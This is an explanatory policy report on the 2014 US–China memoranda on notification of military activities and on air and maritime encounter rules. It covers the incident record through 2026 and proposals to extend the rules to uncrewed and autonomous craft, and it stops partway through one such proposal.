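# The 2014 US–China military confidence-building memoranda as a base for agreements on AI and autonomous systems

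## The two memoranda of 2014 and how notification works

The US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed two memoranda of understanding shortly before a summit in Beijing, where Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced them on 12 November 2014. The first, here called the Notification memorandum, covers notice of major military activities. The second, the Encounter memorandum, sets rules of behavior for the two countries' ships and aircraft when they come close to each other. Glaser and Vitello (2015), in *US-China Relations*, call the memoranda the first US–China agreements on maritime confidence-building measures, after discussions that went back to 1998. Neither memorandum mentions artificial intelligence, but they come up in debates about military AI because they are standing written arrangements to which the two ministries could attach new rules.

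A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step, such as notice, observation or agreed conduct, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. Arms control limits the weapons themselves through caps, cuts or bans, often with inspections. In *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, McKeon and Melamed put dialogue first, then transparency and CBMs, with limits on weapons only as a long-term goal. They doubt that China would accept limits sooner, because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American one, it has no experience of intrusive inspection, and it fears that information about its forces would help an enemy destroy them in a first strike. A CBM leaves both sides free to build and deploy what they like, so rivals can sign one without giving up much. For the same reason, it does little when the two sides understand each other well but disagree.

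### Why the two militaries wanted rules

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan Island, where the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The plane did not leave China until July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, and for some time afterwards Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved contacts with the PLA only case by case.

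A forum for preventing such accidents, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), had existed since January 1998. It grew out of the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. Naval and air officers of both countries meet under the agreement to discuss safety. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) compares it with the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which gave crews tactical procedures and gave the two governments a way to arbitrate complaints. Confrontations between American and Soviet forces became fewer and less severe. The MMCA had much the same meeting format but no detailed rules of the road.

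Still, Redden and Saunders did not think a lack of rules was the main problem, since general rules of navigation already applied to both navies. China regarded American surveillance inside its exclusive economic zone (the belt, up to 200 nautical miles wide, in which a coastal state has special rights over marine resources) as hostile and illegal, and its crews deliberately took risks to deter it. Fear of escalation, its own growing surveillance of the Americans, and détente had led Moscow to sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. In 2012 Redden and Saunders found none of these motives strong enough between Washington and Beijing, but guessed that this might change in 10 to 15 years.

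China had long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it seemed to imply enmity of the US–Soviet kind, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *US, China Agree on Military Protocols* (2014). Then, at a summit in Sunnylands, California, in June 2013, Xi proposed both measures, and he later told the PLA to finish them in time for Obama's visit. In August 2014, a Chinese J-11 fighter flew within 20 feet of a US Navy P-8 patrol plane and rolled over the top of it. Dutton (2015) argues in *MOUs* that this incident energized the US government before the November summit. It can't have started the talks, because they had already been on the presidents' agenda for over a year.

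By January 2015, Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow of the PLA Academy of Military Science, saw the Soviet comparison as a point in the agreement's favor. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou noted that only the United States and the Soviet Union had signed anything similar before, and took the Encounter memorandum as American recognition of the PLA's growing strength.

### The shared design

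Both memoranda are voluntary and of unlimited duration. Either side can end them by written notice, and the two sides settle disagreements by consultation, with no court or outside arbiter. The *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, as published by the U.S. Department of Defense, has no waiting period between notice and exit. Its operative verbs are "should" and "intend" instead of the "shall" usual in treaties, and it uses the word "sides" instead of "parties". The consequences of ignoring it are political.

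The Encounter memorandum does not change older obligations. Its recitals, in the text hosted by the USC US-China Institute, cite the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), which bind all vessels of both countries, including warships. If either country withdrew from the memorandum, its navy would still have to follow the COLREGs.

The main texts set out purposes and procedures, and the annexes contain the working detail. The two sides can add an annex by mutual consent without reopening the rest. In September 2015 they added two: rules for air-to-air encounters, which became Annex III of the Encounter memorandum, and a mechanism for crisis calls, which joined the Notification memorandum. They did this less than a year after signing the memoranda, which is quick for two militaries with this history. But either side can veto an extension, and the memoranda put no pressure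 on a side that prefers to wait.

### What the Notification memorandum asks for

The Office of the Secretary of Defense in Washington and the Foreign Affairs Office of the Ministry of National Defense in Beijing exchange the notifications. The main text sets the aim of gradually and reciprocally improving their "scale and frequency" by adding annexes to the original two.

Annex I covers policy and strategy. Each side intends to brief the other on defense white papers, strategy documents, major speeches and the like. Where appropriate, the briefing may come before or at the time of publication. Either side may ask for more information, including a meeting with a document's principal authors. This could be very useful to an analyst trying to work out what a phrase in a white paper meant, but the annex mostly covers material that both governments are about to make public anyway.

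Annex II treats the observation of exercises as a form of notification. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The host picks an exercise that it is running alone or with others, and sends a written invitation at least eight weeks ahead.
2. The invited side accepts or declines in writing, through the same offices.
3. If other countries are co-hosts, the host seeks their consent first. It also informs the remaining participants.
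4. The host sets the program for the observers, while the two sides settle the make-up of the visiting team between them.

One goal of Annex II is a "concrete and measurable" demonstration of growing openness, but the annex contains no measure of it. It sets no minimum number of invitations and no exercise size above which an invitation is required.

Annex I applies when either country issues a white paper, and Annex II applies when either wants the other's officers to watch an army exercise. Neither annex requires advance notice of a particular deployment or weapons test, such as sending an aircraft carrier into the western Pacific or firing a missile across it. The memorandum's title could easily lead readers to expect advance notice of such activities, and some well-placed readers did. In *Breakthroughs in the US and China's New Military Relations*, Zhang (2014), then deputy director of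 the Chinese navy's research institute, wrote that the mechanism mainly meant telling the other side in advance about large exercises, generally with their time, location, force strength and objective. Zhang may have had future annexes in mind, but the 2014 annexes contain no such list, and an invitation under Annex II reveals only the exercises that the host has chosen to show.

A working group led by colonels, senior colonels or civilians of similar rank should review each year how the notification mechanism is working. At least two weeks before the review, the two offices set an agenda and exchange papers listing the notifications since the last one. This exchange is the closest the memorandum comes to verification, because the group can ask about any notification that appears on only one side's list. The group then writes a joint assessment for the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the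 regular US–China meeting on defense policy, and should meet immediately before those talks. The two offices may also consult at any other time, and may issue a public statement if both agree to it.

The memorandum is public, but neither side should share the content of notices it receives with third parties without the other's written approval. Both annexes repeat this restriction. "Third parties" includes allies, so the Pentagon should not pass a Chinese notice received under this mechanism to Tokyo or Manila unless Beijing agrees in writing.

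### The missile-launch annex

In November 2014 the White House's priorities for further work already included a mechanism for the two countries to inform each other of ballistic missile launches, as well as rules for air encounters. They agreed on the air rules within a year but never adopted the launch annex.

Launch notices help the other side distinguish a missile test from an attack, since the two can look alike in the first minutes. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such notices in 1988, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats that agreement as a model of technical risk reduction that survived extreme political tension. An article in The Diplomat, *US-China Need a Missile Launch Notification Deal* (2014), urged the United States and China to include a similar arrangement in their planned notification mechanism. It also reported the Chinese answer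 at the time, that China, as the weaker power, had not reached the point where such discussions were appropriate. This was probably not an objection to launch notices in general, since China had signed a bilateral agreement on them with Russia in 2009.

Instead, each country gives notice at its own discretion. On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and told the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France less than 24 hours ahead. The United States reciprocated with one-time notice of a Minuteman III test that November, and a senior Pentagon official said that Washington was still seeking an agreement, as Aliyeva (2024) reported in *US wants to conclude agreement with China on notification of ICBM launches*. On 6 July 2026 China launched a missile from a submarine in the South China Sea that flew roughly 7,300 kilometers. It gave the United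 States and Japan a few hours' notice and Australia about 23 hours, according to Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*. A State Department official complained to The Washington Times (2026) that China was testing nuclear-capable missiles outside any "regularized mechanism" for advance notice.

The standard used in these complaints is the Hague Code of Conduct, a multilateral code on ballistic missiles to which China does not subscribe. Its members give one another at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, including the launch area, direction and general class of missile. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on everyone to give at least that much warning, as OODA Loop's *After China's missile test, US and allies demand 24-hour warning next time* reported.

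A discretionary notice has uses for China that a duty to notify would remove, so Rodgers and colleagues go a little far in seeing no downside for China in giving proper notice. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chinese diplomats cited the 2024 notice as evidence of transparency, and Beijing still decides whom to tell and when. Secrecy looks like a weak argument against notice for tests over open ocean, because Rodgers and colleagues could work out from navigation warnings alone that China may have considered a second launch for the same day, over Japan.

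On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps for managing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control had taken place three years earlier, and China declined to follow it up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

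### Suspension, return and the public record

Disputes over Taiwan have also interrupted the meetings on which the memoranda depend. On 5 August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, China's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the MMCA meetings and talks between theater commanders. A Defense Ministry spokesman called the measures "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate", China Daily reported. The PLA had earlier suspended exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and the Pentagon had cut contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

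China cancelled meetings but left the memoranda in force. The two offices could in principle go on sending notices under the Notification memorandum, but its yearly review lost the talks it reports to. Those talks were already irregular, and after the January 2020 round they met only once, in September 2021, before China called them off. They resumed on 8 and 9 January 2024, after Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to this the previous November. Navy Times' *US, China defense talks resume as two sides meet in Washington* (2024) quotes an official's estimate that a quarter of the sessions was spent scheduling other talks. Another round followed in Beijing that September, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Between the rounds of January 2020 and January 2024, the yearly review therefore had only one round of talks to report to.

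It is unclear whether the colonels used even that slot. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021) does not mention a notification review in its chapter on contacts with the PLA in 2020. The recurring exchanges it lists include the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an MMCA working group in May and a new working group on crisis communications. It also records that the PLA declined to attend the MMCA meetings scheduled for that December. The omission is only weak evidence that no review took place, since officials may have counted it as part of the larger talks.

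The public record of the Encounter memorandum is clearer. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai under the MMCA from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how the encounter rules had been carried out that year. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports that the crisis communications group held its fourth meeting earlier that month, in Washington, and gives a general assurance that dialogue continued at different levels. Neither announcement mentions notifications.

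There is no public count of briefings under Annex I of the Notification memorandum or invitations under Annex II, partly because of confidentiality. The Chinese navy's first appearance at RIMPAC, the large American-led naval exercise near Hawaii, was in the summer of 2014, before the memorandum was signed, so it is not an example of its use. The missile notices of 2024 and 2026 are the best-documented warnings between the two militaries, but no annex required them. Outsiders cannot tell how many notices the two offices have exchanged, how early they arrived, how often one side turned down an invitation, or whether the two lists at a review ever matched. They can hardly tell whether the mechanism is in steady use or has lapsed.

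### How each side judged it

In the months after the signing, American and Chinese commentators agreed that the memoranda were a real step but differed on the obstacles to further progress. Dutton, then at the US Naval War College, saw the Notification memorandum as an attempt to build habits of communication and make China more transparent. Zhang expected fewer misjudgments but listed three obstacles, all of them American: arms sales to Taiwan, close reconnaissance along China's coast, and US laws restricting contacts with the PLA. Zhou preferred the Encounter memorandum because it was tactical. Zhou wrote that the existing dialogues all dealt with strategic questions, whereas sailors and pilots meet every day. By that standard, the Notification memorandum is closer to the existing dialogues, since it involves white papers and colonels reporting to a policy meeting.

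Some American critics went further. In their view, as the Congressional Research Service described it, the main problem between the two militaries is competing interests more than misunderstanding. If so, more briefings will change little. This seems right about surveillance flights, where each side knows exactly what the other is doing and why. It is less convincing about missile tests. The July 2026 launch came from waters where China keeps its missile submarines and followed a realistic attack trajectory. A radar operator with a few hours' warning and few details could have misread it, even if the two governments understood each other's interests well.

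## The rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and how they have been kept

The Encounter memorandum has a short main text and three annexes. Annex I contains the terms of reference, Annex II the rules for ships meeting ships, and Annex III the rules for aircraft meeting aircraft. A supplement later added Annex III and some air terms in Annex I; China signed it on 15 September 2015 and the United States three days later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015).

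The annexes contained few new rules of conduct. Dutton pointed out that no American ship or aircraft crew had to change its procedures, because the memorandum repeats rules that both countries had already accepted. He saw this as the memorandum's merit, because it put pressure on the PLA to fly and sail the way the Americans said they already did.

### The older rules underneath

The COLREGs govern how ships steer to avoid collisions. A ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it. When two ships under power cross, the one with the other on its right-hand side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. If the ship that should give way does nothing, the other may maneuver to avoid a collision, and it must do so once the first ship can no longer prevent one alone.

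The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a non-binding naval code of 2014, also gives navies that don't normally work together a common set of signals and radio procedures. A handbook on naval law (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022) lists 21 participating countries, including China and the United States. In August 2016 the destroyer USS Benfold practiced the code with the Chinese ship Daqing near Qingdao. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the ships signaled each other into lead and trail positions and talked in English and Mandarin, with Chinese officers on Benfold's bridge.

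For aircraft, the memorandum relies on the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention governs civil aviation and mostly exempts military aircraft, but it requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their military ones. Kraska and Pedrozo, in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, describe a wider customary duty to fly with due regard for the safety of all other aircraft. This standard of care requires a pilot to watch for other traffic and not endanger it. A pilot can breach it without hitting anyone, but because it specifies no distance or speed, a government accused of a breach can nearly always dispute it.

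### The ship rules

Annex II combines these sources. Ships should keep a safe distance, as the Center for Maritime Strategy notes, and make contact early. The annex discourages simulating attacks, performing aerobatics, firing weapons, shining lights into bridges or cockpits, using lasers, and approaching unsafely in small craft. It also confirms that ships and aircraft may pass through a warning area, a zone one side has announced as dangerous, for instance because of live firing.

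Much of this list resembles the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which bars each navy from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban to simulated attacks on the other country's nonmilitary ships. The US–China memorandum has had no such extension in twelve years.

### An intercept under the air rules

Suppose an American reconnaissance plane is flying over the South China Sea, outside any country's territorial airspace, and a Chinese fighter goes up to meet it. Under Annex III, the encounter should go roughly as follows.

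One crew calls the other in English on an internationally accepted distress frequency, identifies itself and says how it intends to maneuver. The annex encourages this call but, as Kraska and Pedrozo observe, also states that neither crew is obliged to communicate. The fighter then closes at a controlled rate. *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war* (Tordesillas, 2015) quotes an analysis by the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, according to which "a prudent pilot" avoids an uncontrolled closing speed, harmful use of lasers, and anything that limits the other aircraft's ability to maneuver safely.

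Once the fighter is alongside, its commander is responsible for safe separation, while the American crew should avoid "reckless maneuvers". Neither crew should use uncivil language or rude gestures, although The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* found no evidence that insults played a part in any recent encounter. The same duties apply when the fighter leaves, and it should announce its turn and move away without rolling over the other plane or crossing in front of it.

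Annex III sets no minimum distance, because the danger depends on much more than distance. Two aircraft flying side by side in daylight, 500 feet apart, on steady courses and in radio contact, are fairly safe. If one closes at 100 knots, it covers that distance in three seconds. Forecast International's *China's Aircraft Intercepts Brazenly Risk Disaster* (2023) explains that in darkness pilots see less, react more slowly and judge depth poorly, even with night-vision equipment. A fixed minimum would also encourage pilots to fly right up to it. Glaser thought the flexible rule sensible but disliked that it leaves split-second decisions to Chinese fighter pilots who often lack experience. Kraska and Pedrozo add that each side judges separation by its own national rules, so there may be no common standard even on paper.

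Another clause loosens the rules further by saying that crews should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). Each side decides for itself what its missions require. Safe flying is easily compatible with identifying and escorting a plane, but it may not be compatible with making the plane's crew uncomfortable enough to leave. The American military would probably have wanted a clause like this whatever China wanted, since it resembles the Pentagon's own standing instructions for flights over the high seas.

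### Whether the annex helped or harmed

In *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, Glaser (2015) thought the air rules deserved far more attention than they had received. In the analysis that Tordesillas quotes, Glaser credited Xi with recognizing the danger of accidents and considered the rules for military aircraft of different countries to be new.

Kraska and Pedrozo, both specialists in the law of the sea, thought the annex was harmful. They argued that China already knew its legal duties and chose to ignore them, so restating binding duties with "should" instead of "shall" only weakened them. They objected most to the line about reckless maneuvers by the intercepted aircraft. After the 2001 collision, China had accused the slow, four-engined EP-3 of veering into the fighter, and they expected the new wording to strengthen such claims.

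Their legal worry seems overstated, since the memorandum leaves the older treaties in force. Their prediction about blame was more accurate. After the intercept of December 2022, described below, the PLA's Southern Theater Command replied that the American plane had ignored warnings and made the dangerous approach itself. But China had made the same argument in 2001, when it had no annex to cite.

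### The record in the air

On 15 September 2015, the day China signed the air rules, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Military Aircraft?* (2015) reported that the RC-135's crew called the intercept unsafe, but that the Pentagon did not call it that and saw no sign of a near collision. Glaser counted at least five incidents in 2014 and found that they were less frequent in the following year.

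The improvement did not last. On 21 December 2022, according to the US military, a Chinese J-11 flew in front of an RC-135 over the South China Sea and came within 20 feet of its nose, forcing the American pilot to maneuver to avoid a collision. On 26 May 2023 a J-16 crossed in front of another RC-135, which had to fly through the fighter's wake. The EurAsian Times' *China's J-11 Flanker-L 'Softens' US Air Force* (2023) lists further approaches early that year, at 30 feet on 11 January, 20 feet on 7 February and about 70 feet on 15 February.

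In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft since the fall of 2021, about one every four days and more than in the whole decade before. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. The Pentagon defined the category by conduct, not by a set distance. It included reckless maneuvers, close approaches at high speed, lasers, and the release of flares or chaff (strips that confuse radar) near an aircraft. A week after the Pentagon published these figures, a J-11 came within 10 feet of a B-52 bomber at night. In a statement quoted by Forecast International, the United States expressed concern that the pilot was "unaware of how close he came to causing a collision".

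Pentagon officials said in 2024 that risky intercepts of American aircraft had become rarer since the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, but they gave no total. Chinese accounts of the latest review of the rules, in November 2026, contain no figures either. The public figures are therefore most complete for the worst two years, with little for the three years since.

### Close approaches between ships

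Ships come dangerously close less often, but there are clear cases. In September 2018, by the US Navy's account, a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of USS Decatur near a reef in the Spratly Islands. On 3 June 2023, in the Taiwan Strait, another Chinese destroyer overtook USS Chung-Hoon on its left side and crossed its bow at 150 yards, according to Seapower's *USINDOPACOM Statement on Unsafe Maritime Interaction*. Chung-Hoon held its course and slowed to 10 knots. The Chinese ship then crossed again from the other side at 2,000 yards.

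The Chung-Hoon case is easier to judge than most intercepts because the COLREGs assign each ship's duties. The Chinese destroyer was overtaking and had to keep clear until it was well past. It passed ahead of the American ship at less than that ship's length, about 170 yards. If the published account of the movements is right, the Chinese crew broke a binding rule, regardless of the memorandum's softer wording. Neither side can cite a comparable rule for encounters in the air, which is one reason arguments about intercepts last so long.

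### What the counts can and cannot show

Comparing Glaser's five incidents with the Pentagon's 180 does not show that the memorandum failed. Glaser counted incidents that had become public, while the Pentagon counted everything that its crews reported and its officials classed as risky. The distance between aircraft in a single incident can also be uncertain. Published accounts of the August 2014 intercept of a P-8 patrol plane variously give the gap as 20, 30 and 50 feet.

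The number of encounters also changes from year to year. If American flights and Chinese intercepts both doubled while risky intercepts rose by half, a smaller share of intercepts would be risky, even though there were more risky ones. To judge conduct, an analyst would need to know the total number of intercepts, including routine ones, and neither military publishes that number.

Almost all the detailed data come from the American side. The US military chooses which videos to declassify and has good reason to release the most alarming ones. The videos still show real dangers, such as a J-11 flying a few feet from a bomber. The PLA has complained of some American maneuvers, but outsiders have no comparable list of those that Chinese pilots thought unsafe.

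Finally, nobody can observe how the same ten years would have gone without the memorandum. Intercepts of allied aircraft, which the memorandum does not cover, offer only a weak comparison. In October 2023 a Chinese J-10 flew close to a Canadian CP-140 patrol plane near the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China the Diaoyu. ICAS's *Maritime Affairs Program (MAP) Handbill Spotlight* judged the encounter in the footage relatively stable compared with the American cases. But one case proves little, and allied aircraft fly fewer missions, in different places, for governments that Beijing may want to treat differently.

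The timing of the decline that officials reported suggests that political instructions affected how Chinese pilots flew more than the rules or the reviews did, although the rules may have given the instructions something definite to refer to. China suspended the meetings that review the rules in August 2022, in the middle of the Pentagon's two-year period. The decline began with the summit of November 2023, before the meetings resumed. *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* (Clark, 2024) reports that they resumed on 3 and 4 April 2024. The text of the rules stayed the same throughout.

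### Pilots' conduct or reconnaissance

American officials blame the incidents on the way Chinese pilots fly, while Chinese officials blame them on the American flights themselves. The day after the Chung-Hoon encounter, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent such incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

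This stems from the dispute over the exclusive economic zone. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, other countries have freedom of navigation and overflight there, provided that they have due regard for the coastal state's rights. The United States takes this freedom to include surveillance. According to Kraska and Pedrozo, China has long held that only nonmilitary ships and aircraft have this freedom, or that foreign militaries must give notice or obtain consent. Both sides can therefore appeal to "due regard", the Americans to argue that a fighter pilot should keep a safe distance and the Chinese to argue that the reconnaissance plane shouldn't be there.

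The memorandum does not address this disagreement. The recitals in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) note that China is a party to the convention and that the United States "supports and observes" the customary law reflected in it. Each government can accept that wording without changing how it interprets the convention. Within days of the announcement, China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) concluded that the memorandum was a step forward but would probably fail to prevent some incidents because it avoided the basic disagreement. Another China-US Focus paper takes the more patient view that two nuclear-armed states that cannot settle such a difference should at least manage it.

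The dispute also makes it unclear where the rules apply. In October 2015, after an American warship sailed past a reef where China had built an artificial island, MarineLink reported that some experts were unsure whether the rules applied in all waters or only in those that both sides regard as international.

China's explanation accounts for why the aircraft meet, and why they meet so often near its coast. It doesn't account for a gap of 10 feet, since a fighter can easily watch a reconnaissance plane from 500 feet. The American explanation fits the distances better, but it contains two claims. One is that Chinese pilots lack skill, as the American statement on the B-52 suggests. The other is that commanders use dangerous flying as a policy, which is how Forecast International says observers now see it. The reported fall in risky intercepts after the 2023 summit favors the second claim,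 because pilots across an air force don't become more skillful in a few weeks. Both claims could be true if commanders order close passes and some pilots fly them badly.

If China carries out these maneuvers to create risk, a rule that reduces risk would require it to give up something it finds useful. The International Crisis Group calls this an "asymmetric interest in risk reduction". In its view, such mechanisms can make an unwanted conflict less likely, but the outcome still depends on officials' restraint.

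### Coast guards and maritime militia

The memorandum's rules cover military ships and aircraft, but China also patrols with its coast guard and a maritime militia, fishing boats whose crews work under state direction. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels crowded the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable south of Hainan. By the Pentagon's account, one was a navy ship, two were civilian patrol ships and two were trawlers. If the same thing happened today, the memorandum would cover only the navy ship, at least as China reads it.

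Obama and Xi committed in 2015 to developing similar measures for coast guards. *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* reports that China considered its coast guard outside the existing text at the time, but argues that the existing rules could cover it. MarineLink noted that CUES does not cover coast guards.

The Chinese think tank SCSPI argues against extending the rules to coast guards in *Why Are the China-US Military Rules of Encounters Inapplicable to Coast Guards?* It says that the PLA is now strong enough to deal with American forces without help from the coast guard or fishing boats, that the US military cannot name a dangerous encounter with either in the past decade, and that the COLREGs already govern these daily meetings. The COLREGs do bind trawlers as well as destroyers, but they are about avoiding collisions and contain nothing on lasers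 pointed at a cockpit or guns trained on another ship. If no dangerous encounters have taken place, an extension may be unnecessary, but it would also be easy for China to accept.

The gap probably matters more to the Philippines and Japan, whose crews meet Chinese coast guard ships far more often than American crews do. But the memorandum is bilateral, so even an extended version would not protect them.

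### The reviews of 2026

Since the MMCA talks resumed in April 2024, the two sides have met each spring and each November. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) reported a session in Qingdao in November 2024. Baird Maritime's *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese Navy says* mentions another in April 2025, the first working-level military talks of President Donald Trump's second term. At the November 2025 session in Hawaii, the two sides discussed "typical cases" of encounters at sea and in the air, according to CGTN (2025). Discussing cases is more useful than a general exchange of views because a disputed case shows where the two sides interpret the same rule differently.

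The working group met again in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described the forum as a discussion between operators about reducing "unsafe and unprofessional encounters". The Chinese navy's account, reported in *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026), stressed equality, respect and the two presidents' agreement on strategic stability. *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, in The Standard, reported that the two sides evaluated how crews had followed the rules since the 2025 meeting and agreed that good communication helps frontline troops act more professionally. The American delegation included the US Coast Guard, as it had in 2024 and 2025, so the relevant American officials would already be present if China wanted to discuss the coast guard gap.

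The annual session in Shanghai that November coincided with a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. The officers held their yearly review of the rules and discussed measures to improve safety, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quotes Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, who saw a need to refine the rules regularly. Neither account mentions a new annex or any change to the existing ones. The two sides also discussed topics for the 2027 working group, but neither account lists them.

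## Proposals to extend the encounter rules to uncrewed and autonomous craft

The Encounter memorandum was written for ships and aircraft with crews. Its rules refer to commanders and pilots, but both countries now operate craft with no one aboard. People steer some of these remotely, and others are autonomous, meaning that software chooses some of their actions. China showed eight extra-large uncrewed submarines at a parade in September 2025, according to NSPC (2026), a policy center at the University of Virginia. The US Navy flies a large reconnaissance drone, the MQ-4C Triton, over the South China Sea. The drone has completely replaced an older crewed plane there, according to Hu Bo, the director of SCSPI, in SCMP's *US drone use in South China Sea increases risk*. In July 2026, *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (Altman and Rogoway,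 2026) reported a kind of encounter that the memorandum's drafters did not plan for.

### Whether the memorandum covers a craft without a crew

In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the retired US submarine officer Thomas Shugart writes that the memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. He reads CUES, the naval signaling code, the same way.

The encounter rules are hard to extend to drone boats because the usual legal definition of a warship requires a crew. In a text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under military discipline. A drone boat can carry the marks, and an officer ashore could perhaps count as its commander, but it has no crew. The same text defines an auxiliary vessel, without mentioning a crew,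 as one that the armed forces own or exclusively control and use for noncommercial government service. If the two ministries agreed to treat drone boats as auxiliaries, they might close part of the gap without redrafting anything.

The problem is milder for uncrewed aircraft. CUES mentions them, and Shugart does not say that the 2015 air rules exclude them. He finds that the rules on avoiding collisions are ambiguous when one aircraft is uncrewed and barely cover what two uncrewed aircraft should do when they meet.

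The COLREGs define a vessel as a craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A drone boat large enough to carry cargo probably fits this definition, but a small underwater sensor may not. The Lowy Institute compares the situation to the early years of the submarine, when states settled its legal status by using it. That process is slow, and China and the United States have already had one dispute over the status of uncrewed craft.

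### The glider seized in 2016

On 15 December 2016, the crew of USNS Bowditch, an unarmed American survey ship, was about to recover an underwater glider that had been measuring water temperature and salinity. *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* (Fravel 2016) describes how sailors from a Chinese submarine rescue ship used a small boat to take it first. Bowditch's crew protested by radio that the glider was American property, according to a press report quoted in CIMSEC's *Catch of the Day*. The ships were about 50 miles northwest of Subic Bay, in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

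China's Defense Ministry said its navy had removed an "unidentified object" to protect passing ships. This is hard to believe, since the sailors took the glider in front of the ship that was collecting it. Two days after the seizure, the ministry said it would return the glider, and China returned it within the week.

China seized the glider outside the "nine-dash line" that marks its claims in the South China Sea. *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017) found no sign in China's statements that it claimed jurisdiction over those waters, so its justification depended on the glider's legal status. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, called the glider an American vessel with sovereign immunity, the rule that one state may not seize another's government ships. Mark Valencia, an adjunct scholar at a Chinese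 government think tank, replied in The Diplomat (2017) that a glider carries no people and has no crew, so it is neither a vessel nor a warship. The US government also held that the glider had sovereign immunity, as *Regulatory Obsolescence in the Technological Age* reports, and the Pentagon called the seizure inconsistent with international law and with professional standards at sea.

Under the Encounter memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. The Chinese sailors broke this rule if the glider was a military vessel, but otherwise the memorandum did not cover the incident.

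Uncrewed craft may invite interference because nobody aboard can resist or get hurt. Valencia expected attacks on drones to become a tool of coercive diplomacy for this reason. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart writes that this flying would have violated the 1972 incidents agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. He also concedes that no confidence-building measure would have stopped a pilot or government that meant to do it. A clear rule would at least have removed the excuse that drones weren't covered. In 2016, however, an excuse also helped to settle an incident, because China could say it had "verified" that its unidentified object was American and return it without admitting fault.

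### What Shugart would change

Shugart's full proposal is in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He proposes amending the 2014 Encounter memorandum, its 2015 air supplement, and CUES. The COLREGs and the international rules of the air would also need changes, but those go through UN agencies. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization was planning binding rules on autonomous ships for 2028.

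He proposes three stages. In the first, the United States would declare that its own uncrewed craft will follow the memorandum, the supplement and CUES. Allies and partners that have signed CUES would make matching declarations about it; he names Japan, Australia, Indonesia and Singapore among them. Each government would keep the right to suspend its promise.

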